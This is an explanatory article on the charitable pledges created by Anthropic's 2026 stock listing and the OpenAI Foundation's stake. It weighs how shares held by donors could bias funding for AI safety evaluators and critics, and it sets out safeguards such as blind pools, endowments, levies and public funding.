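When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven co-founders joined the few people who could give on Moskovitz's scale. Each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published that spring, had estimated Moskovitz's whole fortune at roughly half that. All seven co-founders say they will give most of this wealth away, and many Anthropic employees have pledged shares too.

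This money could end AI safety's dependence on one couple's donations. But the donors grow richer when AI companies prosper, and part of the field's job is to scrutinize those companies and sometimes argue for restraining them.

### What Anthropic's people have promised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The table values each promise at $83 a share. The two employee figures are estimates by the news site TechCrunch, scaled down from a share price of about $95.

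| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a subsidiary it owns |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20bn | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | about $46bn | Anthropic has reserved shares, but employees must give first |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112bn | Not legally binding |

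These come to about $248 billion, but nearly half of that is the co-founders' pledge. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

The $112 billion figure is about right. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces each founder's shareholding from the prospectus. The seven holdings total 1.70 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price, and 80% of that is $113 billion. But the pledge's paper value has risen quickly from about $21 billion in January, based on the estimates of the founders' wealth in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026).

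Anthropic's matching of employee donations is probably the firmest promise to outside charities. The company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees donate, and one for every share from newer staff. It has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. About half of its 5,300 employees take part.

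Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will serve the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Based on the company's share count in June, the fund is 5%, the founders' pledge 8%, and the employees' pledges and match nearly 5%. The total is about 18%, close to the company's figure, but it falls to about 10% without the revocable pledges.

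### Who controls the money, and when can it move?

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people.

The choice also frees the fund from the rules for charitable foundations. An American private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year and publish a list of its grants. On $70 billion, that would be $3.5 billion a year, nearly twice what all funders together expect to give AI safety in 2026. Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending and says it will explain the fund's governance in the coming months. As a listed company, it must disclose to investors anything important to its finances, but a $10 million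 grant to a safety group would probably be far too small to require disclosure.

Anthropic's board can, but doesn't have to, add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the board could first do this at about $124.50 a share.

Anthropic's directors oversee the fund. The co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. This is a check on the founders, but even directors chosen by the trust are responsible for the company, so the board is not a neutral judge of which of Anthropic's critics deserve a grant.

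So far there is little sign that the fund will pay for scrutiny. Anthropic has discussed only one use in any detail, helping workers whom AI displaces, and it says its own safety research will stay inside the company. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which would still allow grants to evaluators and for most policy research. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but found it too abstract to judge, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

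The employees' money is more likely to reach AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of it would go there or to organisations linked to effective altruism. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027, although they can release some of their shares around May.

Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities. Donors can't take back shares they have put in such an account, but no law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

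### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's charitable money has a stronger legal footing. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. By spring 2026, the stake was worth about $220 billion. As a charity, the foundation must use its assets for charitable purposes, and it made commitments on safety to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

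The foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work on coping with AI's risks. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had also funded a lot of work in that area. The foundation's expected AI safety giving in 2026 is about $250 million, which is 1% of the $25 billion and roughly a thousandth of its stake.

The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. But when the deal took effect, the same people sat on both boards, except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and had to stay off the company's board. A group that wanted to investigate OpenAI would therefore be asking OpenAI's directors for money. The foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI shares, so if its committee stopped a profitable release, the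 foundation could have less money for curing diseases.

### Where does $37 billion a year come from?

Nan Ransohoff, who runs work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that new AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. She expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and assumed that donors would spend 10% of that money each year.

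Berger compared the result to four or five Gates Foundations. He added that it would still be less than 10% of American giving.

The $370 billion looks reasonable, or even low. Anthropic's four promises and the OpenAI Foundation's stake together come to about $468 billion at the valuations above. The 10% annual spending rate is much less certain. If donors spend 5% a year, the minimum for a private foundation, the estimate falls to $18.5 billion. If share prices also halve and a third of the promised money never arrives, it falls to about $6 billion. If donors do spend 10% a year and share prices don't grow, the assets would halve in under seven years, so donors could not keep giving $37 billion a year indefinitely.

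The record of earlier donors suggests that the lower payout is more likely. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they think the technology could bring either disaster or enormous benefits. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects them to give quickly, but Anthropic is one of his partners.

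Most of this money will go to causes other than AI. But if 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, that amount would match all the funding the field is expected to receive from funders in 2026.

### How shares can bend scrutiny

Pledging shares in an AI company to charity reduces a donor's selfish reason to protect the company, but it also gives him an unselfish reason to do so. If a new safety law cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $2 billion. If he planned to give away 80% of his shares, only $400 million of the loss would be his own, and the other $1.6 billion would come out of his future gifts. He might sincerely oppose the law because that money could have bought malaria nets.

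Grantees can acquire the same interest. An evaluator expecting a gift of 100,000 Anthropic shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, would lose $830,000 if it published a finding that lowered the share price by 10% before it could sell. That potential loss could discourage it from publishing even if nobody at Anthropic threatened it.

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and led the rewriting of its safety policy in February 2026. The new policy recommends that AI companies commission outside reviews of their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. As more Anthropic staff become donors to the field,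 there may be fewer groups that are both competent to review the company and financially independent of it.

Critics also expect a bias in what gets funded. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing them down. Donors who agree with him will favour model testing and technical research over groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is hard to assess, since a grantmaker with no AI shares could also think a pause is unrealistic or a mistake.

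No one has measured whether money from AI companies or their staff changes what evaluators report. In medicine, reviews of large numbers of drug studies have found that studies paid for by manufacturers have favourable conclusions more often than the rest. The reviewers could see this only because they had many similar studies to compare. AI safety has a handful of evaluators, who test different models in different ways, so a bias of the same size could go unnoticed for years.

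### What will evaluators accept?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, from their executives, or from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". Read literally, this policy would allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer. METR says it has usually been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

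Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Much of its work is publishing data that outsiders can check, so taking this money may be less dangerous than it would be for a group that judges whether a model is safe. Still, Epoch did not disclose until December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

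The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff. They may have private rules, or may never have needed any, but outsiders can't tell. The strictest written rule Transformer reported belonged to its own publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and currently none from their employees. But Tarbell takes money from Longview, and Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer also has an interest in how people view the field's donors.

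Donor-advised funds make such rules harder to apply because they let donors give anonymously. A group that wants to refuse money from AI staff has to insist on knowing who is behind each gift. It also needs other funders. An evaluator with a year's spending in reserve can afford to return a large donation, but one that is three months from closing will be tempted to loosen its policy and keep the money.

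### Are knowledgeable donors better than none?

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. An engineer who has trained large models can recognise a safety test that a company could easily game, which most philanthropists could not. Many of these employees also chose Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But Wenar thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is inherently risky, and that donors will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide rules.

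Their political giving so far hasn't served only to protect AI profits. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. By March its employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians whom AI safety advocates were trying to elect, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its unusual structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

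But a company can support moderate rules that it already follows, or that would cost its rivals more. It would be stronger evidence if employees funded work that might stop Anthropic from training its next model. Most employees won't have much money to give until the spring of 2027. Researchers could then compare the grants of Anthropic donors with those of equally well-informed donors who own no AI shares, such as academics. If the Anthropic donors gave much less to critics of Anthropic but just as much to critics of OpenAI, the likely reason would be their shares or their loyalty to the company.

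More than 2,500 donors should at least be harder to displease all at once than one couple. But they work for the same company, own the same shares and often share a view of AI, so the case for having several large funders applies only partly to them. A fall in Anthropic's share price would also shrink all their gifts together, perhaps just after a scandal that needed investigating.

Many donors may also simply follow Coefficient's advice. Berger told Smith that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In July he said he didn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new philanthropy, but that he had basically no idea how much of the money would come to it.

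### Older ties

AI safety's main donors had links to AI companies long before Anthropic went public. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. This was four times the total it had given to AI safety by the previous October. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and stayed until 2021. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

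It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares, so the conflict of interest was different from today's. A board seat let a safety-minded funder see what OpenAI was doing and argue for caution. It also gave the largest donor in AI safety some responsibility for a company that its other grantees might need to criticise. Karnofsky's influence is unclear because board discussions are private.

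In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, for years the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Moskovitz was also an early investor. The field's two best-known private funders therefore both stood to gain from Anthropic's success, and a researcher who wanted a donor with no stake in the company had few options.

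Moskovitz and Tuna have since tried to reduce their conflict of interest. Their spokesperson told *The New York Times* that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit, which the spokesperson did not name, so that they would not profit personally. This removes their personal gain, but if they still influence how the non-profit spends its money, a higher Anthropic share price gives them more to give away, as it does for a founder who has pledged his shares. Selling the stake and investing the proceeds elsewhere would remove that incentive too.

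### Could safeguards make the money safe to take?

A **blind pool** would collect money from many donors and let managers choose the grants. The managers would not tell donors who applied or tell grantees who gave, so a donor could not punish a group for a hostile report. But if nearly all the donors owned Anthropic shares, grantees would still know what kind of report the donors would dislike. The pool would be much safer if it sold all donated shares as soon as it received them and promised grants for several years at a time.

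An endowment would provide more independence, because the donors could not stop the payments. At a payout of 4% a year, $1.25 billion would provide $50 million annually, more than the average of Coefficient's recent grants to Redwood Research. Anthropic could endow this with less than 2% of its Public Benefit Fund. However, the donors could not easily correct a badly run endowment.

Both arrangements need an independent board. Its independence depends mostly on who appoints its members, who can remove them, and whether they own shares in the companies under review. The OpenAI Foundation's overlapping directors would not be independent overseers of a fund for scrutinising OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees come closer, but they choose directors for a company and do not award grants to its critics. A better board would have fixed terms and members whom no AI company could dismiss. It would also publish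 every grant and refusal, because a board can look independent while quietly turning down the most awkward applicants.

A **levy** would require AI companies to pay for independent scrutiny. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies and funded it with compulsory fees from those companies. A company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its fee. If AI companies had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. It would also collect money from companies whose founders have no interest in AI safety and are unlikely to donate.

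Levies can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. American drug companies pay fees that cover a large part of the Food and Drug Administration's budget, and every few years the agency negotiates performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees. Critics think this has made the agency too concerned with reviewing drugs quickly. A legislature could lower the risk with an AI levy by setting the rate for a long period and keeping the companies out of decisions about what to test.

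**Public funding** from general taxes would cut the financial link to the companies altogether. But governments have been slow to provide much of it, and ministers who want a national AI industry to succeed have their own conflict of interest. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund in June 2026. If such a fund held shares in AI companies, the public would get part of the new wealth without waiting for anyone to honour a pledge, but the government would lose money whenever its own inspectors found something seriously wrong.
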